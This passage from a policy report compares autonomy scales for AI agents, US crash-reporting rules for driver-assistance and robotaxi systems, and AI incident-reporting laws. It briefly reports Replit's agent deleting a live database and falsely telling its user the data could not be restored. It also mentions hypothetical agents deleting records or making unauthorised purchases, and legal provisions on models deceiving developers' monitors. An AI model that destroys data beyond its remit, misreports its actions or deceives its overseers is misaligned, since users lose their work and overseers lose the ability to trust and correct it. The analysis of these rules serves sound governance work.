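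*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines six levels by the rights a system exercises without a person involved at the moment of action. A system gains the right to use tools at the third level, to act at the fourth and to delegate at the fifth. An organisation chooses a level for each class of task by balancing the expected harm against the cost of review, so the same agent could have one level for reading invoices and another for paying them.

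*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses the five user roles as one input to a risk rating. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, levels 3 and 4 as medium, and level 5 as high. The assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as reversibility, data sensitivity and the scale of possible harm. A single score of 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, which calls for controls such as outside validation and continuous monitoring.

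In ARC's seven worked examples, the autonomy level never changes the resulting tier. Both Level 5 examples also score 3 on several dimensions, which would have put them in the top tier anyway. A system that only advises people, at Level 1 or 2, is also in the top tier because it may handle regulated data.

Two research surveys propose scales for particular fields. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) grades agents that manage and analyse data on a scale from L0 to L5, modelled on the SAE levels. Up to L4, the scale mostly describes how responsibility passes from people to the agent, but L5 also requires the ability to invent new methods. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels for medicine. A clinician confirms every decision at the first level, reviews the agent's output before acting on it at the second, and handles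 only exceptions at the third. The survey found no system that fully reached the third level. A scale for one field can be more precise because the work and the responsible professional are known in advance.

No regulator or standards body appears to have adopted any of these scales as a rule for general-purpose agents. The EU AI Act refers to varying degrees of autonomy but does not divide them into levels. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has published four non-binding levels, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce. In the first, the system only makes recommendations. In the others, it acts after a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts without any human involvement. As head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Reavis (2026) proposed six levels in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* but described them as an invitation to a conversation.

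### One agent in two settings

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to replace an outdated software library throughout a project. For the first half hour the agent shows her each command and waits for approval. She then turns off the permission checks and goes to lunch. The model, tools and files are the same in both periods. These are the closest matches on five scales:

| Scale | Asks before each command | Runs unattended |
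|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, user's role | Level 1 or 2 | Level 4 or 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | A.2 | A.4 |
| Cihon and colleagues, human involvement | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | A3 | A4 |
| Reavis | Level 1 | Level 4, or 3 if software enforces limits |

All five scales include the change, but it starts at different levels. Reavis gives a coding assistant that asks before every action as an example of Level 1. Zheng and colleagues place an agent that carries out a multi-step task with human approval at A3. If a supplier advertised a "Level 3 agent", one buyer might expect it to ask before acting and another might expect it to act freely within limits.

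Some placements are also uncertain within a single scale. Among the user roles, Level 1 fits the approvals in the first half hour, but a Level 1 user also does the planning, which this agent does itself. The "approver" role is Level 4, although the programmer approves far more at the start. While she is at lunch, the agent is at Level 5 only if all she can do is switch it off. If it would stop to ask for a missing password, it is at Level 4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3 without specifying its approval settings, so a reader could defend A.3 for either period.

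Most of the agent's other scores stay the same. On the code-inspection scale, only one of the five attributes has to change, because the agent could run any command from the start. Its capability remains C4, the level Zheng and colleagues give to advanced coding agents. An inspector reading the code might not find the change, because the code of a product that lets users choose contains both settings.

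Reavis's scale has no good level for an agent that a programmer leaves to do an ordinary task unsupervised, for example over a lunch break. Level 4 assumes that people monitor the agent and can stop it quickly, and at Level 5 the agent sets its own goals. Leaving an agent unsupervised like this is an easy way to cause an accident.

A user can change an agent's autonomy level by altering one setting, and can change it back later the same day. Some modes put an agent at two levels at once, because they let it edit files freely but make it ask before running most commands. A certificate of the agent's autonomy level would have to cover the most permissive setting available, even for users who never choose it. That setting is not rare among Claude Code sessions.

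### Who assigns the level, and who can check it

Under most of these proposals, someone with an interest in the outcome sets the agent's autonomy level. Under ARC the assessor selects it, and at ExxonMobil the company that wants to use the agent does. This is reasonable for internal tools, because the company knows what the agent can access and will bear much of the loss if it fails. It is a weaker safeguard when customers or the public would bear the loss.

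Outsiders can check some facts about an agent's autonomy and oversight. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, including autonomy levels, approval requirements and emergency stops. They used public documents and corrections from developers, and a second person reviewed every entry. They had to settle discrepancies by discussion for only 37 of the 1,350 entries. Independent raters would probably disagree more often, because reviewing an answer is easier than producing one from scratch.

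Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. For platforms on which customers build agents, they assessed the most capable version a customer could readily set up. Outsiders can therefore establish what a product allows, but not which mode a particular user has chosen. Staufer and colleagues also found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Without a right to obtain documents and logs, an outside assessor would have to rely on what the developer chose to publish.

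### Whether levels track harm

The user-role levels are a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is. Feng and colleagues give Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, as an example of Level 5, although its mistakes would at worst ruin a game. They list Replit Agent at Level 3, but a month after the date of their examples, it deleted Jason Lemkin's live database.

A lower level is also safer only if the person carries out the role it gives them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a Level 4 agent can be about as risky as a Level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval from the user. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the planted dangerous command, so an approval requirement may remove little of the risk.

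An agent's autonomy level can become outdated when the product changes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that new tools, memory or reasoning can alter an agent's whole profile, and ask at what point it becomes a different agent. The renewal rule for certificates covers changes made by the developer, but users can often connect tools themselves, which could invalidate a certificate without the developer's knowledge.

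### Levels, profiles or neither

Supporters of levels want a common language for describing agents. Reavis argues that companies cannot explain their agents to boards, regulators or insurers without one. He also proposes stricter oversight at higher levels. A business owner could authorise a Level 1 agent and review it once a year, while a Level 4 agent would need an executive's approval and perhaps a weekly review. The data-agent survey adds that when one term covers both simple assistants and autonomous systems, users expect too much and nobody knows who is responsible for failures.

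The ten competing scales do not share a common vocabulary. In the scale by Morris's group, "consultant" is the AI's role at Level 2, while in the user-role scale it is the person's role at Level 3. "Collaborator" is the AI's role at Level 3 in the first scale and the user's role at Level 2 in the second. A standards body could solve this by choosing one scale, as SAE International did for cars, but the public might still misunderstand it, as has happened with the SAE levels.

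The argument for profiles is that autonomy is only one source of risk, as the comparison of AlphaGo with Claude shows. But profiles are harder to turn into rules. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions have six grades each, which allows 1,296 combinations, and ARC's twelve dimensions allow more than half a million. A regulator can't write separate duties for each combination, so it has to group the profiles into a few categories, and how it groups them matters a great deal.

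Liu and colleagues base a system's overall risk level on its worst score, because low risks elsewhere should not cancel out a serious one. The principle is sound, but it makes a low rating hard to get. Of their seven examples, four are high risk, three are medium and none is low. Even a tool that only suggests code while the programmer types is rated medium, although they expect low risk for that type of deployment in their own guide. If regulators applied such a scheme widely, the top tier could include too many systems to help them decide which to examine first.

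Detailed scoring doesn't remove the need for judgement either. Under ARC's rubric, an agent with full authority to carry out transactions should score 3 for authority to act. Yet ARC's worked example of agents that make purchases and payments gives them a 1 for authority to act and reaches a medium rating. ARC acknowledges that different users may score the same system differently.

An organisation could also list what the agent may do without being asked, what it can access and who is monitoring it, instead of using a scale. A list avoids disputes over whether an agent is at Level 2 or 3, and an engineer can check it against the agent's permissions. It is less convenient for a buyer comparing many products. The user-role levels could still serve as a heading for the list, because they at least indicate how much attention the developer expects from users.

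### What a level could trigger in law

A level that describes the user's role could reasonably trigger legal duties about that role. The controls in the first table are a good starting point for those duties. If a developer offers a mode in which the agent asks only before risky actions, the law could require the developer to let users decide which actions count as risky. If the developer offers an unattended mode, the law could require a working off switch and a log. An inspector could check for these controls without settling how autonomous the agent is.

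An autonomy level should not be treated as proof of safety, because it doesn't specify how often the agent makes errors or limit the damage it can do. The level also should not settle liability by itself. Calling the user an "approver" does not show that the approval prompts gave her enough information to judge an action, or that an ordinary person could have kept up with them. Safeguards against serious damage, such as backups and spending limits, should depend on what the agent can access, not on whether it asks for approval first.

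The greatest danger is a legal threshold based on the developer's stated intention. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how an agent is designed to operate, much as SAE defines driving levels by the manufacturer's design. If a law imposed strict duties from Level 4 upwards, a developer could avoid them by having its agent present a plan and invite comments before each job, calling the user a consultant, and claiming Level 3. The classification would stand even if most users accepted every plan unread, just as Tesla could keep City Streets at Level 2 by leaving the driver responsible.

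A regulator could make it harder for developers to claim too low a level by classifying a product by the most permissive mode an ordinary user can switch on. It could also require a published record of interventions, as it could for cars. Lassiter and Bent list the human intervention rate as a simple measure. If a developer claimed that users closely supervised its agent, but those users almost never intervened, the regulator could ask for a test with planted errors before accepting the lower level.

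Developers could object that this rule would punish them for offering an unattended mode that most customers never use. The regulator could address much of that objection by applying the extra duties only while the mode is on. A firm would then avoid those duties if its software, and not just a written policy, prevented employees from turning the mode on.

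## How mandatory crash reporting works and what it misses

A regulator that wants to know how often an automated system fails has to get most of the facts from the company that makes it. For cars, NHTSA has required companies to supply these facts since 2021 under its Standing General Order. It has received thousands of crash reports, many within days of the crash. But a company has to report only the crashes it hears about, and some makers hear of far more than others, so the published counts can't show whose cars are safer.

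### Which crashes companies must report

The order applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it. There were 106 in May 2026, including car makers, suppliers of driving automation and operators of driverless fleets. Drivers and dealers do not have to report.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, covers a crash if it happened on a public road in the United States and the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement. The order would therefore cover a driver who pressed the button, got no response and crashed ten seconds later, even though the system never switched on.

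Whether the company must then file a report, and how soon, depends on the harm and the type of system:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody died or went to hospital for treatment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| An airbag deployed | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
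| A vehicle needed towing, with none of the above | No report | Within 5 days |
| Property damage only | No report | By the 15th of the next month, with an exception for minor damage |

The harm can be to anyone in the crash, so if a Level 2 car hits another car and only the other car's airbags deploy, the maker must still report it. The exception in the last row applies when another vehicle ran into the automated one and the damage was $1,000 or less.

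The five days start when the company receives "notice" of the crash, which may be long after it happened. Notice means information from any source and in any form, including a lawsuit, a news story or data from the car, whether or not the company has verified it. If the company later learns something important, such as that the system was engaged after all, it must update the report the following month. But NHTSA does not require companies to look for further details.

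A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, the maximum penalty for one report filed 90 days late would be about $2.5 million.

### What the public can read

NHTSA publishes the reports each month as a spreadsheet. It removes personal information, including the last six digits of the vehicle identification number and the day of the crash, but leaves the month and year.

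Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the crash narrative. NHTSA withholds them until its chief counsel rules on the request. Without these fields, which outside researchers would need most, a reader may learn that somebody died in a crash with a Level 2 system engaged, but not which software was running, whether it was meant to work on that road, or what the car did.

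*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars were stationary. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more fatal crashes found in NHTSA's filings and raised the same problem with redaction.

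NHTSA's staff can still look for defects because they receive the full text, but the redactions stop outsiders from checking whether NHTSA has missed a pattern. NHTSA says it publishes most of the form because police and public crash databases already make this kind of information widely available. That is also a good reason to publish a plain account of how a crash happened, though a company may have a fair claim to keep a technical detail in it secret.

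### What changed in June 2025

The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, reduced what companies must report. NHTSA kept the order itself, although some people had expected the new administration to abolish it.

The amendment's most important change for Level 2 was to remove the tow-away trigger. For example, if a Level 2 car runs off a bend and is towed from a ditch, but the airbags do not deploy and the driver is unhurt, the maker no longer has to report the crash. Losing these reports matters because in crashes where drivers had accidentally switched off Tesla's Autosteer, the car typically left the road. The loss is limited because, according to the carmakers' alliance, airbag deployment is now the most common reason for a report.

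The new version of the order limits the tow-away rule to automated driving systems. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new versions, nevertheless describes the rule as unchanged, and NTSB still listed it as a Level 2 trigger in its 2026 report on the Ford crashes. Anyone comparing the number of Level 2 reports before and after June 2025 should allow for the change, because the number could fall without any improvement in safety.

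NHTSA also extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, those involving a death, a trip to hospital or a vulnerable road user, from one day to five. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, even though NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. It adds that companies tended to contact the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. The change seems reasonable, because four extra days matter much less than the weeks that can pass before a manufacturer hears of a crash at all.

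Two further changes removed paperwork. When several companies share responsibility for a car, only one now has to report a crash, unless another has different information. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly statement that they had nothing to report. That saves time, but when a company files nothing, NHTSA no longer has written confirmation that the company knew of no crashes.

Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) welcomed the decision to keep the order but called the amendment a missed opportunity because it did nothing about companies that underreport crashes.

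### The dispute over renewal in 2026

US agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, to collect information from the public. NHTSA received a three-year approval for crash reporting in March 2023. In March 2026, it asked for comments on a renewal and received 14. In May, it asked the office to reinstate the approval for three more years, with the order unchanged.

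Consumer Reports (2026) supported the renewal but objected to the redacted narratives and to the definition of notice. It argued that a maker can collect data from its cars to improve its product and still say it had no notice of a crash, because it did not design the data collection to detect crashes. It proposed that any company technically able to receive data from its cars should have to identify and report incidents.

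The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the industry, wanted NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports. It argued that the driver remains in control of these cars and that NHTSA gets information about defects from other sources, such as complaints. If reporting continued, it wanted the 30-second window cut to five seconds, in line with a rule used in Europe, and the deadline changed to five business days.

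The Alliance also said that NHTSA had underestimated the work involved. NHTSA estimates two hours per report and about $2.4 million a year in labour for all companies together. The Alliance is right that this estimate covers writing reports but leaves out the crashes a company has to examine and rule out. From 2018 to 2022, makers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices of death, injury or property damage a year under an older rule. As Level 2 systems spread, makers will have to check more and more of these for signs that the system was on. Much of this screening, however, is needed because cars do not automatically report whether the system was on.

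NHTSA rejected most of the proposed changes. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it replied that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. It kept the 30-second window to allow for the time needed to hand over control and for possible mode confusion. The Autosteer crashes support that choice, because if a driver accidentally switches off automated steering eight seconds before crashing at a bend, a five-second window would exclude the crash.

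NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The Alliance had asked for a formal process like this, arguing that a rule covering most new cars should not rest on an order the agency issued by itself.

### One company files 85% of the reports

NTSB examined the Level 2 reports that companies filed from July 2021 to December 2025. Leaving out developers who were only testing, it found:

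| Car makers | Incidents reported by each |
|---|---|
| Tesla | 2,439 |
| One other maker | 99 |
| One other maker | 60 |
| Eight makers | 10 to 31 |
| Nine makers | Fewer than 10 |

Tesla's reports made up about 85% of the total, which implies roughly 2,870 incidents. Tesla's system may be more dangerous, or its drivers may use it for more miles or on harder roads. NTSB accepted that differences between systems could explain part of the gap but thought it was large enough to suggest another cause, because more than half of the new cars from other major makers can also run at Level 2.

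The most likely cause is telematics, the wireless transmission of data from the car to its maker. About 74% of all reports came from telematics, and Tesla accounted for 95% of those. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported incidents this way, while all the other makers together learned of only about a quarter of theirs, as calculated from NTSB's percentages. Those makers mostly have to wait for someone to report a crash, and a driver who does may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on.

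This gives makers an incentive not to improve their crash detection. A company that installs better detection will have to report more crashes, and will look worse in the published data than a company that reports few because it learns of few, which the rule allows.

The total is also hard to reconcile with NHTSA's forecast of 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year, which is more than companies filed in the first four and a half years combined. NHTSA expects reports to increase as Level 2 use grows, and said in May 2026 that recent filings were consistent with its forecast. If so, reporting has grown very quickly, and the historical totals are a poor indicator of how many reports companies file now.

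### How Ford learned of two fatal crashes

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, when staff who monitor an online forum saw a post about it. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company for details. Ford then reported each crash to NHTSA, as the order required.

Both cars had the equipment to send data to Ford. One program transmitted driving data, including whether BlueCruise was on, but Ford had built it to study the system's performance, not to detect crashes. The program did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed.

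The cars also had 911 Assist, which uses the driver's phone to call emergency services after a crash. It made no call in San Antonio, probably because the driver had not enabled it. The Philadelphia car did call 911, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on, so Ford could not tell from the data that it had to report the crash.

Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. (NHTSA's chart shows 31, probably because the agency decided that some crashes did not qualify.) Sixteen were based on information from drivers or their representatives, and for 11 the database does not show how Ford found out. Ford listed telematics as the source for two, but one of those involved a test of a system still in development, and the description of the other indicates that the driver had reported the crash. So telematics may not have alerted Ford to any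 BlueCruise crash involving an ordinary customer.

NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their makers automatically of any crash that meets the reporting rules. Sixteen car makers in the United States already offer automatic crash notification free on at least some models, usually for five years, and the European Union has required it since 2018. These notifications don't include a signal that Level 2 was on.

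### Why a count is not a crash rate

A simple formula gives the number of reports to expect from a maker:

**expected reports = miles driven with the system engaged × reportable crashes per mile × probability that the maker learns of the crash**

The second term measures safety. The other two depend on how much people use the system and how well the maker detects crashes. With invented numbers, two equally safe fleets could produce very different counts:

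| Invented example | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system engaged | 2 billion | 400 million |
| Reportable crashes per million miles | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reportable crashes | 1,000 | 200 |
| Probability that the maker learns of each | 90% | 5% |
| Expected reports | 900 | 10 |

Fleet A's maker files 90 times as many reports, although its cars are equally safe. Extra miles account for a factor of 5 and better detection for a factor of 18.

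NHTSA does not ask companies how many cars they have on the road or how far people drive them, so nobody can work out a crash rate from the reports. The Alliance rightly cited this as a weakness of the data. The obvious remedy is to collect the mileage, but NHTSA declined to do so. It says the order is meant to give early warning of possible defects, not to compare companies. It also says it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation, as it did in its letter to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility.

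Dividing reports by miles alone would not make the comparison fair. In the example, Fleet A would have 0.45 reports per million miles and Fleet B 0.025, so Fleet A would still look 18 times as dangerous. If Fleet B's cars crashed twice as often as Fleet A's, Fleet B's maker would file 20 reports instead of 10, and its cars would still look nine times as safe as Fleet A's. Publishing such a rate could be worse than publishing none, because people would reasonably assume the comparison was fair.

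To correct for detection, a regulator would need an independent list of crashes that happened with the system on, to check how many the maker had reported. Such a list is hard to build from police reports, the obvious source, because officers usually can't tell whether a Level 2 system was engaged.

### What the Ford cars recorded and what they lost

Police could not have learned from the Ford cars' standard recorders whether BlueCruise was on. Investigators had to combine data from several devices, each with gaps:

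| Source | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module, which contains the standard crash recorder | 5 seconds of speed, braking and steering | The same |
| Driver monitoring module | 5 seconds of gaze data | 5 seconds of gaze data and one picture of the driver |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing | 2 seconds before impact, with very low-resolution pictures of the road |
| Transmitted BlueCruise data | Ended five and a half minutes before the crash | Nothing from the trip |
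| Transmitted driver monitoring data | Two alerts in the last half minute | Ended 23 seconds before the crash |

The San Antonio car's BlueCruise module failed to save its data, and NTSB never found out why. Ford suggested that the crash had cut the power, but police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, so it still had some power. Only that module recorded collision warnings, so there is no record of whether the car gave one.

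The module in Philadelphia worked as designed, but its two-second recording began too late. Investigators could not determine from it how the car ahead had moved before it swerved, or whether that car had hidden the stopped cars until the last moment.

Investigators also needed Ford's help to read the data. Ford technicians extracted and decrypted the files and had to get a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. A local police department investigating a less prominent crash would be unlikely to get that help.

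Federal rules did not require any of the BlueCruise data. They set standards for event data recorders, the devices that store a few seconds of data around a crash. Makers don't have to install one, though NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of cars from model year 2021 had the capability. A rule that NHTSA issued in December 2024 lengthens the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds and raises the frequency from two readings a second to ten. Recorders still won't have to store any information about automation, such as whether the driver or the car was steering.

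European rules go further and require recorders to store the status of every safety and accident-avoidance system. This has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. According to the NTSB, the record covers the 30 seconds before the crash. The rules do not name partial automation, but they cover adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, so an investigator can tell whether both were on.

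NTSB wants recorders in new US Level 2 cars to store whether the system was available and in use, any alerts to the driver, and any faults in the automation, driver monitoring, emergency braking, collision warning and lane-keeping systems. These data would also make the crash reports more useful, because a maker can't tell NHTSA that its system was engaged if the car did not store that fact. A record of alerts would help to distinguish a driver who ignored three alerts from one who never received any.

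### Late reports from Tesla

Tesla's telematics does not guarantee prompt reports. On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query, an inquiry into whether a company is meeting its legal duties. The agency had found numerous reports from Tesla about crashes that had happened several months or more earlier (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice. According to NHTSA, Tesla had submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis.

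Tesla blamed its delayed crash reports on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025). NHTSA wanted to establish the cause and extent of the delays and assess Tesla's remedy (Shepardson, 2025, *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*). It sent Tesla a letter on 25 September (NHTSA, 2025, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*) and wrote again on 10 October. No finding or penalty appears to have followed by early December 2026.

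Whether Tesla broke the rule depends on where the data were during those months. If the cars had failed to transmit them, Tesla may not have had notice, and the deadlines may not have started. If the data had reached Tesla's computers but nobody had processed them, the excuse is much weaker, because the definition of notice includes information from any internal source in any form. The published records do not show which happened.

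Delays also make the data temporarily misleading. A researcher who downloaded the spreadsheet before a late batch arrived would have undercounted recent Tesla crashes and might have concluded that the cars were getting safer.

### Cruise's incomplete account

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, knew about its crash immediately. But its first written reports to NHTSA under the order described the collision and left out the most important part, that the car then dragged the pedestrian it had hit. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit the pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

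A reader of those reports could have concluded that the Cruise car had little chance of avoiding a person thrown in front of it, but would not have learned about the separate fault that the dragging revealed. The car failed to recognise that somebody was underneath it and dragged them while carrying out a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safer. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month to change how they behaved after a collision.

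California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver on 24 October 2023, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million and to report in more detail on its operations. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December.

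The fines were small for a company that was spending billions of dollars. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could not carry passengers in driverless cars in California without them. Customer-owned Level 2 cars need no equivalent permit, so a maker that files an incomplete report about one has less to lose.

Some commenters on the 2026 renewal asked for independent verification of the reports. NHTSA refused because verification would delay reports that are supposed to arrive while the evidence is fresh. Instead, it compares the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints. Speed is a good reason not to verify reports before companies file them, but NHTSA could audit a random sample afterwards, including the video.

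### What the order has achieved

Before 2021, NHTSA relied mainly on complaints, news coverage and older reporting rules. Under those rules, manufacturers reported deaths and injuries every three months, and only when somebody had claimed that a defect was to blame. The reports did not identify cars with driving automation. By the time a report arrived, the owner might have repaired or scrapped the car.

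Within days of a manufacturer learning about a crash, NHTSA can now find out whether the automation was on, in time to send investigators to examine the car. Its analysts spend about 15 minutes on most reports and look further into those that raise concern. The agency has not said how many investigations began this way, but one clear example is its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, which followed four crashes that Tesla reported under the order.

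Publishing the crash data has also been useful, even with the redactions. The NTSB could measure the differences between makers only because the database exists, and journalists have used it to find fatal crashes that had received little attention.

A few reports of similar crashes can reveal a defect even when the overall count is incomplete, and NHTSA can then demand logs, mileage and design documents. But this early warning works much better for makers that learn of most of their crashes. If a maker learns of 90%, a fault that has caused five crashes will probably have produced four or five reports. At 5%, the same fault would have to cause about 80 crashes before NHTSA could expect four reports.

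## Incident reporting rules for AI and how they would apply to agents

If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records, no AI incident law in force in December 2026 is likely to require anyone to report it. The European Union, California and New York have adopted reporting rules that mainly cover deaths, failures of critical infrastructure and catastrophes. By contrast, if a driverless taxi does $2,000 of damage to a parked car, its operator must report it to NHTSA by the middle of the following month.

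### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority | Not required |
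| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The same harms | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | Annual report to the legislature from 2027 |
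| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | California's definition | 72 hours | A state office | Not required for individual reports |

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may cover few systems so far because an amendment adopted this year postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Under *Article 113*, those rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring. For AI in products that other safety laws cover, the European Union chose 2 August 2028, citing delays to technical standards and national authorities. Until then, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense and so nothing to report.

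In 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for applying Article 73 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026 and noted that the draft also covers overlaps with other EU reporting duties.

The reporting duty for general-purpose models took effect earlier, in August 2025, and covers the most capable models, whichever products they run in. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the code's third draft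 also committed signatories to describe the chain of events and the root cause.

California's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law reserves the term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
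- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires only four items on the state's reporting form: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer could provide all four without stating which tools an agent had or what permissions it was using.

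New York originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but amended the Act in 2026 to use California's definition. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, according to CIO Dive. The state attorney general will enforce the Act, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

The United States appears to have had no federal mandate to report AI incidents as of May 2026, based on the survey of existing rules in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Robusto, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had proposed a voluntary national reporting hub in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025). State reporting rules may face legal challenges because a presidential order of December 2025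 told the Justice Department to contest state AI laws in court, though the order could not repeal those laws by itself.

The survey by Mengesha's group also overlooks China. Since 2023, China has required generative AI services to give users a way to report problems, and the services must report illegal content to the government (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). These rules mainly concern the content a model generates, so they would not obviously cover an agent that deletes data.

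None of these rules appears to have produced public statistics. EU authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports they receive. California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, which tracks such filings, listed none in August 2026. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object that the California law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation and discrimination.

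### An ordinary failure under each rule

Suppose a wholesaler asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer database. The agent mistakes 6,000 live accounts for duplicates and deletes them. Backups restore most of them, but the wholesaler loses $60,000 in missed orders. A software company built the agent using another company's model.

Article 73 would not apply, because tidying a customer list is not a high-risk use. The model's developer would have to report only if the loss counted as serious harm to property, which is doubtful, and only if it heard about the loss. California's rule would require an injury, a catastrophe or a deceived developer. The table compares this failure with three others:

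| Failure | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the wholesaler's accounts | No | Probably not | No |
| Agent makes a $4,000 purchase nobody authorised | No | No | No |
| Agent deletes a hospital's emergency triage records and a patient dies | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply | Yes, if the developer learns of its model's role | Only if this counts as "loss of control" |
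| Model deceives its developer's monitors, with no harm yet | No | Probably not | Yes, if it materially increases catastrophic risk |

None of these rules would have covered the Replit deletion. The agent wrongly told its user that he could not restore the data, but California's clause covers only deception of the developer.

Older laws fill part of the gap. If the wholesaler is in the EU and its records contain personal data, it may have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours, because accidental loss of such data is a breach. But the notice doesn't have to identify the agent or the model, so the authority could receive fifty similar notices without finding out that the same product had caused all the losses.

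### What counts as an incident when no airbag fires

Airbag deployment is a good basis for requiring a crash report because a sensor triggers it. With an AI incident, someone usually has to judge whether harm occurred, how serious it was and whether the AI caused it. Definitions of an AI incident differ on all three points. The OECD's definition covers injury, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment, so it would probably include the wholesaler's loss. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also accepts "near harm".

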